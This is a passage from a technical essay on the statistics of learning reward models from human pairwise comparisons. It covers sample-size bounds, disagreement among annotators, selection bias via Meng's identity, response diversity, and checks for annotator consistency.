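One comparison per person can be enough if the developer assumes something about how people differ. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount.

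Under this assumption, the response with the higher average utility always wins a majority of choices. If two responses have the same average utility, people who prefer one are balanced by people who prefer the other equally strongly, and each response wins exactly 50% of choices. Raising one response's average utility then raises its share above 50%.

The sign estimator uses this by training a reward model to predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible. Ordinary training also rewards the model for matching the exact percentages, which can distort the ranking even when preferences are symmetric. If utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, the error in the direction of the estimated weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

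Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 people simulated by a language model, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. Its results differed from the population's average preferences on about 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. The simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the method can help even when its symmetry assumption is false.

It can also fail badly. In the 30%–70% example, the sign estimator would choose B because most people prefer B. Aouad and colleagues criticise RLHF with a similar example, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other, but their own estimator would make the same mistake there. Symmetry is most doubtful when a minority cares much more than everyone else, and single comparisons of two responses can't show whether it does.

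A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't show that people have the same preferences either, because comparisons from people with different preferences can sometimes fit a single model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when this happens. The odds must multiply for the model to fit. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. A developer can check this with one comparison per person.

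With only two responses, though, the model always fits. In the 30%–70% example, it reproduces A's win share of 42.6% exactly and puts B ahead by 0.06, even though A's average utility is 0.09 higher.

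## How many comparisons does a reward model need when people disagree?

A chatbot's reward model has to score new responses that no annotator has seen. It can learn from a limited number of comparisons if scores depend on features that many responses share, such as length or warmth. If everyone has the same preferences, and these depend on d features, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to d. If people disagree, each person may have to supply that many, unless the differences between people also follow a simple pattern.

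### One shared preference over a fixed list

The simplest case has d responses to one prompt, each with a single score that the whole population shares. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how accurately n comparisons can determine the scores under the Bradley–Terry model. With a good choice of pairs, the squared errors of all d scores add up to a total on the order of

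d²/n

and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The average squared error per response is therefore about d/n, so ten times as many responses need ten times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. With 20 responses there are 190 pairs, and estimating all 190 win shares separately to within five points takes about 253,000 comparisons, by the normal approximation. About 25,000 are enough if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the responses are about equally popular, because a comparison between A and B then also helps to determine how A compares with C.

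The result assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the scores lie within a known range. Without that range, a response that won every comparison could have an arbitrarily high score. The comparisons must also link every pair of responses, either directly or through other responses.

Precision depends heavily on how well the comparisons link the responses. Suppose a developer writes ten responses in January and ten in June. Annotators compare every pair within each batch 100 times, but they compare only one January response with one June response, also 100 times. Only 100 of the 9,100 comparisons therefore link the two batches. If all the responses are about equally good, the difference in score between a typical January response and a typical June response has a standard error of 0.24. Spreading the same 9,100 comparisons over all 190 pairs would reduce this to 0.09. The original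 design would need almost seven times as many comparisons to be as precise.

Shah and colleagues prove that comparing all pairs, or comparing every response with one common baseline, achieves the d²/n rate. For these 20 responses, the baseline design needs about twice as many comparisons as the all-pairs design. If each response is compared only with its neighbours in a chain, or if only one compared pair links two batches, the total squared error can be at least on the order of d³/n.

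### Scoring responses nobody has compared

The scores of 20 responses don't determine the score of a 21st. A linear reward model solves this problem by describing each response with d numbers, called features, and scoring it with a weighted sum of them. Once the developer knows the weights, it can score any response. From here on, d is the number of features, not the number of responses.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the features are known and fixed, that everyone has the same weights and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

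C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same whether the chatbot can write a thousand responses or a billion.

C depends on the range of the scores. If the largest possible score rises from 1 to 5, the bound requires about 875 times as many comparisons. The reason is similar to the one in the previous section for why decisive people are hard to learn from.

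Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for data in which annotators rank several responses and the developer splits each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In this bound, n is the number of rankings, so 33,000 rankings count as 33,000 samples even if they produce a million pairs.

The comparisons must also cover enough different responses. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies N items with d features each, where the same item can appear in many pairs. Pairs that share an item aren't independent, which some earlier proofs had ignored. Leaving out logarithms, the paper's method needs on the order of d/ε² different items and dN/ε² comparisons to learn the direction of the feature weights to within ε. The paper assumes that the features follow a bell curve, and it doesn't show that this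 many comparisons are necessary. Still, a million comparisons of the same 20 responses are unlikely to be enough to learn 1,000 weights.

### Coverage

The bound on the weights limits an average error that mostly counts features that differed a lot between the compared responses. The weights on features that hardly varied can still be far off, and a chatbot can exploit those errors.

Suppose response C has appeared in only one comparison, against A, and won. If A's true score is higher by 1, C would win such a comparison 27% of the time. When the reward model learns a separate score for each response, training raises C's score as far as the model allows, and a chatbot that maximises the reward will then choose C. Another million comparisons between A and B would not correct this.

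Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can persist in any amount of data. In their example with four responses, the policy that maximises the learned reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. They propose to score policies pessimistically instead, using the lowest value that is still consistent with the data. The loss is then on the order of

Λ · √(d/n)

where Λ is a coverage coefficient. It is large when the best responses have features that varied little in the comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows with Λ²d, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this.

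Pessimism is hard to calculate for a neural network, but the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original language model has a similar effect, because it discourages responses unlike those in the data. But the penalty can't supply information missing from the data. If annotators in many countries compare only summaries of news articles, the reward model will learn little about how views on family duties differ between those countries.

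### Keeping track of who disagrees

A linear model with one set of weights cannot represent disagreement. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of equal size. One group values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. When the developer pools the comparisons, each response wins half the time against each of the others, so the reward model scores all three equally. But B gives everyone a value of 0.5, while A and C each give half the population 0.

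The average utility is 0.5 for all three, so a developer who cares only about the average loses nothing by pooling. But a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs to know each group's scores.

The most flexible solution is to learn separate weights for each person. Each person must then make a number of comparisons proportional to d, by the bound from Zhu and colleagues, and other people's answers don't reduce that number. The alternatives all assume that people resemble one another in some way.

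### A few hidden types

The population might consist of K types, where everyone of the same type has the same weights. The developer doesn't know each person's type, so it has to infer it from the answers.

A person's type is easy to identify if the types differ a lot. Suppose one type sides with the family on 80% of questions and the other on 20%. Going by the majority of a person's answers to five questions then gives the right type 94% of the time. If the types instead side with the family on 55% and 45% of questions, it takes about 270 answers per person to be right 95% of the time.

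With anonymous rankings, the developer can't classify individuals but may still be able to identify the types. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) summarises earlier results on when this is possible. One method has a guarantee if the types are sufficiently separated. Another result shows that the exact probabilities of every ranking of two and of three items are enough to identify two types.

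Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a method that assigns each annotator to the type that best predicts their answers. Its guarantee has two main parts:

- **Estimation error**, which grows with the number of types and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons from everybody.
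- **Differences between people of the same type**, which more data can't remove. Adding types reduces these differences but increases the estimation error.

### Shared directions

A low-rank model represents each person's preferences as their own mixture of r shared directions, rather than sorting people into types. One direction might run from brief to detailed answers, and another from family duty to independence. Two people can then agree about brevity but disagree about family duty.

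The weights of N people on d features form a table with one row per person and one column per feature. The low-rank assumption is that every row is a weighted sum of the same r shared rows. The developer therefore has to learn r numbers for each person and r for each feature, about r(N + d) in total, instead of Nd. Negahban and colleagues study the same structure for people and a fixed list of items, and prove that their method is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. A model with K types is the special case where r = K and each person's row is one of the shared rows.

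For reward models, Park and colleagues prove a bound under four assumptions:

1. Everyone's true reward is a weighted sum of the same r directions.
2. People's weights are diverse, so that every direction matters to a substantial part of the population.
3. Two sets of directions that make nearly the same predictions must be nearly the same, apart from a rotation.
4. There are enough comparisons for the variation in features in the sample to match the true variation to within 10%.

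If each person makes m comparisons, the squared loss for any one person is then at most on the order of

r/m + r²(N + d)/(Nm)

This bound is for linear features and leaves out logarithms and factors for coverage and the range of scores. The first term is the error from learning one person's mixture, and the second is the error from learning the directions, which everyone's data help reduce. The same bound applies to a new user who makes m comparisons after the developer has fixed the directions. Park and colleagues also prove that the squared loss can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of r/m, at least when r is above six.

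Zhong and colleagues use a similar low-rank model for groups and train a single chatbot policy for all of them. Their guarantees also require the shared directions to be correct, the groups to be diverse and the data to cover the relevant responses. The developer must also know which group made each comparison, and people must answer honestly instead of exaggerating to influence the result.

*LoRe* (2025) tests the low-rank idea on language models. It predicted new users' preferences from little data more accurately than the methods it was compared with, and it still worked well as the number of users grew.

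### Ideal points

In the models so far, someone who likes detail always prefers the more detailed response. In an ideal-point model, each person has a preferred position, such as a length of 200 words, and likes responses less the further they are from it.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) use this idea for reward models in *PAL*. A neural network places responses in a space where distance reflects how people judge them. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes. For a new user, the developer keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights.

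Ideal points need about as much data as shared directions. If responses A and B have positions x and y and a person's ideal point is z, the difference between the squared distances is

|y − z|² − |x − z|² = |y|² − |x|² + 2z·(x − y)

The part without z is the same for everyone, and the rest is a sum of features weighted by z. An ideal-point model in r dimensions is therefore a low-rank model plus one shared term.

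Chen and colleagues found in experiments that PAL was about as accurate as much larger reward models. They also found that some existing datasets contain little disagreement to learn from, because annotators were given strict instructions.

### How much the assumptions save

The table is for 10,000 people and 1,000 features, with five types, directions or dimensions. It shows how many numbers the developer has to learn and how the guaranteed loss depends on m, the number of comparisons per person. The losses leave out constants, logarithms and coverage.

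| Assumption | Numbers to learn | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model per person | 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million | √(1,000/m) |
| Five types | 5 × 1,000 weights + 10,000 labels = 15,000 | Shrinks with the fourth root of m, but not below a minimum set by differences within types |
| Five shared directions | 5 × (10,000 + 1,000) = 55,000 | √(32.5/m) |
| Ideal points in five dimensions | About 55,000 | Experiments only |

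Shared directions reduce the number of values to learn by a factor of 182, but they lower the bound on the comparisons needed by a factor of only about 31. If separate models needed 10,000 comparisons per person, or 100 million in total, shared directions would need about 325 per person, or 3.25 million in total. If a method could reach the r/m limit, 50 per person would be enough.

The fourth assumption may cancel part of this saving. For linear features, it holds once there are about d comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* checks its predictions against each person's own comparisons, so this minimum probably applies to each person separately. If so, the theorem's guarantee applies only once everyone has made about 1,000 comparisons, or 10 million in total. The method might still work with far fewer.

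### Minorities outside the shared directions

The reduction depends on the whole population fitting the same few directions. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 people differ only along five directions, while the other 100 care about something else, such as whether advice is compatible with their religion. Adding a sixth direction would require only 11,000 more numbers, but a developer who has settled on five may never notice that one is missing.

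A least-squares fit keeps the five directions with the largest sums of squared weights. If 9,900 people have weights of about 1 on the weakest of the five, its sum is about 9,900. The sum for the religious direction is 100 times the square of the minority's weight. It would replace the weakest direction only if those 100 people cared roughly ten times as strongly as everybody else, with weights of about 10 or more. Reward models minimise a different penalty, but a small group is likely to be at a similar disadvantage.

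If the model leaves out the minority's direction, it predicts 50% whenever two responses differ only in their religious acceptability. More comparisons from the same population won't change that, and the omission barely lowers average accuracy over all users. PAL also can't represent anyone whose preferences are more extreme than all of its prototypes, because a weighted average always lies between them.

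Including the sixth direction satisfies the first of Park and colleagues' assumptions but makes the second, diversity, hard to satisfy. Diversity requires the squared weights in every direction to sum to a number on the order of N/r, which is about 1,700 here. With weights of 1, the minority contributes only 100. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups with unusual preferences. To learn their direction reliably, the developer would have to recruit more of them than a random sample contains.

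*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss functions used in training as hidden rules for combining people's preferences. The choice of r works similarly, because it limits which disagreements can affect the result.

### Learning directions from anonymous comparisons

All these methods work best when the developer knows which answers came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to find shared directions without this information. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), works as follows:

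1. Turn each behaviour into a list of features with a neural network that learns without preference data.
2. For each comparison, subtract the features of the rejected behaviour from those of the chosen one.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these differences vary most.
4. Keep both orientations of each direction, since one user may want more of something and another less.
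5. Ask a new user some questions, and give more weight to the directions that predict the answers well.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated control tasks, such as driving and moving a robot arm, but not on a chatbot. P3L predicted new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier method that needs annotators' identities, and it took less computation to train.

The result doesn't contradict the limits on anonymous data from the previous section, because the directions in P3L depend very little on what people chose. PCA subtracts the average difference and then measures how widely the differences spread. If an annotator had made the opposite choice, the difference would point the other way but be just as large, so the choices affect the directions only through the average. If two groups of equal size had exactly opposite preferences, the average would be about zero, and PCA would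 find the same directions as if everybody had chosen at random.

P3L finds how behaviours differ, and a new user's answers show which of those differences matter to that user. This can be enough to personalise a system, but it doesn't show how many people in the population hold each preference.

### Large neural reward models

None of these linear bounds gives a sample size for a large reward model, because they assume fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Counting every trainable parameter as a feature would make the bounds as impractical as the earlier ones based on VC dimension.

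In practice, large networks can learn from much less. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a medical-imaging study that trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among only 80 images, which form at most 3,160 different pairs. On test images, the network scored a random positive case above a random negative one 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92). The number of parameters would have been a very poor guide to the number of comparisons needed.

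Keeping the features fixed and training only the last layer would bring a reward model closer to the theory. But its accuracy would then depend on whether those features capture what people disagree about, which the bounds assume.

A developer can instead measure how much data it needs by training on increasingly large parts of its dataset and checking how quickly the error falls. Chen and colleagues separately test how well a model predicts new choices by people in the training data and choices by people who were not in it. If only the predictions for people in the training data improve as the dataset grows, the developer needs more people rather than more comparisons from the same people.

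## When do more samples not help?

More samples reduce the error from chance, but not the error from recruiting an unrepresentative pool of annotators, offering people responses that hardly differ, or recording answers that don't express a stable preference. An estimate based on ten million comparisons can therefore be very precise and still be wrong. The bounds in the earlier sections leave these errors out because they assume that sampling is random and that each answer expresses a stable preference.

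### Selection bias

Suppose 16% of the world's population belongs to a group that chooses response A to the salary question 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. A's win share is then 0.16 × 70% + 0.84 × 40% = 44.8%, so B is more popular. But the developer recruits through a website where the first group makes up 80% of the annotators. As the dataset grows, A's estimated win share approaches 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, so A wrongly appears more popular.

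The difference of 19.2 points is selection bias. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus the variance of one answer divided by n, and only the variance term shrinks as n grows. The table gives the square root of this sum, in percentage points.

| Number of answers | Random sample of the world | Annotators from the website |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.8 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 19.8 |
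| 10,000 | 0.5 | 19.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 19.2 |

Unlimited data from the website are about as accurate as a random sample of seven people. By Hoeffding's bound, 51 random respondents are enough to do better with 95% confidence. Collecting more data from the website also makes the wrong option, A, more likely to win. With 77 annotators from the website, A wins at least 95% of the time.

### Meng's identity

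The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact formula for the error of any sample average, random or not. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes it as

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between people's answers and a variable that is 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. It is unrelated to the intraclass correlation, which has the same symbol. If people who would choose A are more likely to be in the dataset, ρ is positive and the estimate is too high.

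The proof is short. Let R be the 1 or 0 and G the person's answer.

1. The sample average is the population average of R × G, divided by the population average of R, which is f.
2. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f.
3. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

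The formula assumes that people's recorded answers are true, but it assumes nothing about how those people entered the dataset. Under simple random sampling, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1) for a population of N people, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a 2026 review, describes as the formal sense in which random sampling protects data quality. For a simple random sample of the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, a typical ρ would be 0.00008.

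Meng's best-known example uses the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey from that election in which ρ for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Meng imagined a dataset with the same correlation that covered 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Its estimate of Trump's share would be no more accurate than one from about 400 random respondents who all answered truthfully. In an evenly split electorate, the error would be about 2.5 points, but the usual formula would give a margin of error of only 0.06 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

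Sampling more people does eventually help, once the sample covers nearly the whole population. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on Meng's work, points out that a 99% sample has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased. If opinion is evenly split and the missing 1% all agree with one another, the estimate is off by only half a point. If the missing group is 20% of the population, the estimate can be off by 12.5 points, and no preference dataset covers close to 80% of the world.

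### Why the correlation can't be held fixed

The value of ρ usually changes with the fraction of people sampled, so predicting the error of a larger dataset from a single measurement of ρ can give a badly wrong answer. The table applies the identity to the website example, with a world population of 8.23 billion.

| Number of annotators | ρ | Actual error | Error predicted from the first ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
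| 1,000 | 0.00013 | 19.2 points | 19.2 points |
| 10 million | 0.013 | 19.2 points | 0.19 points |
| 1.6 billion | 0.19 | 19.2 points | 0.01 points |

The website recruits the same way throughout, but ρ becomes about 1,400 times as large. The last row is the limit because everyone in the first group has answered by then.

A value of ρ that looks tiny may also be close to the largest possible. Bounds in Meng's article imply that |ρ| can't exceed √(f/(1 − f)) when opinion is evenly split and less than half the population has answered. For 10,000 annotators out of the world's population, that maximum is 0.0011. The election's correlation of 0.005 would be impossible in that dataset, and a correlation of 0.001 would mean an error of 45 percentage points.

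The same caution applies to what Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. If ρ stays fixed, a survey's error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population's size. In the website example, however, the error would still be 19.2 points if the world had twice as many people, because ρ would be smaller. The law therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that population size hardly matters. Meng found that Trump's actual vote shares were, on average, further outside the survey's confidence intervals in states with more voters. But a constant bias would also produce that pattern if larger states had larger samples, because their intervals would be narrower.

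Bias also matters less for some purposes than for others. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey collected about 250,000 US responses a week through Facebook and consistently overestimated vaccination rates. Critics calculated that a week's data were only as accurate as a random sample of 20 people. The survey's operators replied that this applies to estimating the national rate, while they had designed the survey to detect trends and compare places. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, estimated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would have taken a random sample of over 70,000 people early in 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. During part of that time, the survey's ranking became more accurate while ρ got worse.

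A biased preference dataset could also rank responses correctly if the bias raised or lowered all their scores by similar amounts. In the website example, the dataset ranks the responses incorrectly because the overrepresented group likes A in particular.

### When reweighting helps

If the developer knows each annotator's group and each group's share of the population, it can remove the bias in the website example completely by weighting the answers. Each answer from the first group gets a weight of 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, and every other answer gets 0.84/0.2 = 4.2. The weighted estimate then tends to 44.8%.

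Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, as with the country weights earlier, but more data can solve this. The design effect is 3.56, so it takes about 2,630 annotators to match the precision of 738 random respondents.

Reweighting works here because annotators in each group choose A as often as the group's other members do. Suppose instead that the second group's annotators are unusually traditional and choose A 55% of the time, compared with 40% for the group as a whole. The raw estimate is now 67%. Reweighting lowers it to 57.4%, which is still 12.6 points too high and gives the wrong winner. Even with unlimited data, the reweighted estimate would be about as accurate as one from 16 random respondents.

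Statisticians call selection non-ignorable when the chance of responding depends on the missing answers themselves (*Six Statistical Senses*, 2022). More detailed weights may reduce the resulting bias if they account for whatever makes annotators unusual, such as religion or willingness to work online. But the developer has to measure that characteristic and know how common it is in the population, and weighting can't represent a group that has no annotators.

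The developer can't find the remaining bias by studying the dataset, either. Everyone in it has R = 1, so the developer can't measure how R correlates with their answers. Pollsters eventually learn their error from the election result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) used the 2024 US result to show that samples were still biased after the pollster had matched them to the population. Weighting by the result would have removed the bias, but that is possible only after the election.

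There will never be an election on the salary question, so the closest substitute is a small random sample that answers the same comparisons. In the website example, 51 high-quality answers can correct a million poor ones. This is why Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large ones.

### Choices between responses that hardly differ

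Even in a perfect random sample, people can only choose between the responses they are shown. If both responses to the salary question stress the user's own finances, a person who puts family first cannot express that. The answers then carry no information about how much the population values family duty, however many people take part.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked the best of four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

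About 70% of the prompts concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Secular-rational or traditional values**, which contrasts reason and social change with religion and tradition.
- **Self-expression or survival values**, which contrasts individual autonomy with economic and physical security.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used another model, GPT-4o, to score the answers.

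People's scores varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched only 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

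The 41% is only a rough measure of how many people the models serve. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these values, or about seven per dimension if the prompts divided evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three selected responses would typically score about 0.15 above or below 0.5, so part of the variation between people is chance. The models were also less one-sided in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

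The survey shows why sampling more countries may not solve the problem. On these prompts, the two dimensions accounted for little of the difference between countries but a lot of disagreement within each country.

#### Failure on PRISM and the gain from contrast

Developers usually get the responses for comparison by sampling a model several times independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses this way, an average across models of only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

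Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to appear in it. They asked one model to write four responses together and told it to "represent diverse values", without naming any values. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether training could use the difference. The test took its prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset that emphasises values and controversial topics. There were three versions of the candidate responses:

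1. Independent samples from one model.
2. PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models.
3. Contrasting responses from one model.

GPT-4o labelled the response that better expressed a chosen value, such as traditional values. Two sizes of Llama, Meta's language model, then learned from these labels through four methods: example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o also judged whether each trained model expressed the value better than the original model did.

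With either set of independent responses, the fine-tuned models usually beat the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With contrasting responses written by a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time, so these were more useful than independent responses from 21 models.

This experiment used no human preferences. GPT-4o did both the labelling and the scoring, so the results can't show whether people would notice the change. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time about secular-rational versus traditional values and 78% of the time about self-expression versus survival values. Its mistakes are unlikely to explain why only contrasting responses worked, because it judged all three versions.

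More data might have helped somewhat, since independent sampling sometimes produces a traditional response. Raising coverage from 15% to 60% increases the number of sets containing such a response about as much as collecting four times as many sets. If a value never appears in the responses, no amount of additional data is enough. Contrasting generation has the same limit, because it only adds contrasts that the model generates. Zhang and colleagues used contrasting generation to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons from the same five countries.

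### Answers that aren't stable preferences

An annotator has to pick a response even when they have no opinion. Suppose 60% of annotators have a view on the salary question and choose A 40% of the time, while the other 40% have no view and choose at random. A's win share then tends to 44%. We can still find the right winner by collecting more samples, but it takes about 2.8 times as many people because A's share is six points from 50% instead of ten.

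If people without a view instead pick whichever response comes first, and A always comes first, A's win share approaches 64% as samples increase. More samples then only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. Randomising the order brings the estimate back to 44%, but a developer can't randomise every feature of a question that might influence people.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether people's answers reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people's answers to the same political question changed almost randomly over time. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes, where someone answers without having an opinion, from constructed preferences, where someone forms an opinion on the spot from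 whatever seems important. Other answers are mistakes, such as ratings given without reading the response.

They propose four checks, all of which compare an annotator's answers with that same person's other answers:

- **Time:** does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later?
- **Framing:** does the answer stay the same when only the wording changes?
- **Order:** does it stay the same when the responses swap places?
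- **Related items:** are answers to different questions about the same value consistent?

None of the checks detects when annotators understand the task differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both are consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in preference.

#### What the checks found

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the time check to PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and the framing check to PluriHarms, where 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points.

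Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also provide little evidence about the questions that divide populations. Eighteen involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and only four involved ethics or politics. None of those four was classed as a non-attitude.

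The framing check used seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. Three pairs made the same request in different words. On these three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator rated the harm of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and seven pairs are too few to generalise from.

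#### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Its measure of inconsistency, which differs from the four checks, divides the variance of an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the theme doesn't help explain the ratings.

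The researchers split annotators into two halves at the median ratio, then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. The two counts add up to 28, which is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If that is the source, removing the inconsistent annotators flips the labels of only 17 prompts, or about 11%. Removing a random half of the annotators might also change some labels, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

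A high ratio also doesn't prove that someone's answers are unstable. A person who rates one privacy prompt at 20 and another at 80 may have noticed a real difference between them. An annotator who considers everything on the theme extremely harmful will have a low ratio because all their ratings are close to 100. This could partly explain why the more consistent half rated harm 13.19 points higher on average.

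### Does filtering remove minorities?

A filter meant to remove careless answers may also remove people with unusual views, a serious risk when developers remove annotators who disagree with the majority. The checks from Ghafouri and colleagues are safer in principle, because a member of a small minority who answers consistently passes them.

The evidence on whether this protects minorities in practice is mixed. In PluriHarms, race, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion explained very little of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. Black annotators' ratios were only 0.03 higher, with a standard error of 0.04. So there is no sign that the filter would remove any of these groups on a large scale. But with only 97 annotators, the analysis can't rule out small effects, and it provides no evidence about groups that were barely present.

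However, the inconsistent half's harm ratings were 13 points lower, so removing that half would remove many of the people who consider the prompts less harmful. A filter can therefore change the balance of opinion in a dataset while leaving its demographic makeup almost unchanged.

Filtering by repeated answers has a similar problem, because it tends to remove people with weak preferences. Suppose 40% of people always choose A, and the other 60% slightly prefer B and choose it 60% of the time. A's win share is 64%. If the developer asks everyone twice and keeps only those who give the same answer both times, it keeps all of the first group but only 52% of the second. A's win share rises to 70%, and the second group becomes a minority of the dataset. The filter removes people with a weak preference as if they had none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a consistent tendency, such as choosing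 A in 75% of contexts, is a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on.

Telling a weak preference from no real opinion takes many repeated items. For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, or 5% to 8% of that person's work. Each annotator would then have to judge about 190 to 400 items, but the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Even with 15 repeats, someone whose true rate of self-agreement is 75% has about a one in seven chance of giving the same answer on 60% or fewer of them.

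Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Until someone tests this, a developer can at least train models with and without the filter and check which groups and opinions lose influence.

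## How should a fixed budget be divided among people, prompts and repeated answers?

To estimate an average over people and prompts, a developer should get each answer from a new person on a new prompt. To learn how opinion divides on particular prompts, it should ask many people about each of a few prompts.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 answers and wants to know how often people choose the shorter of two responses. An answer counts as 1 if the annotator chose the shorter response and 0 otherwise. We can split each answer into four parts:

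answer = overall average + person effect + prompt effect + remainder

The person effect is how much more or less often than average this person chooses short responses. The prompt effect is how much more or less often than average people choose short responses to this prompt, since short responses suit some prompts better than others. The remainder is everything else, including random error and any unusual reaction this person has to this prompt.

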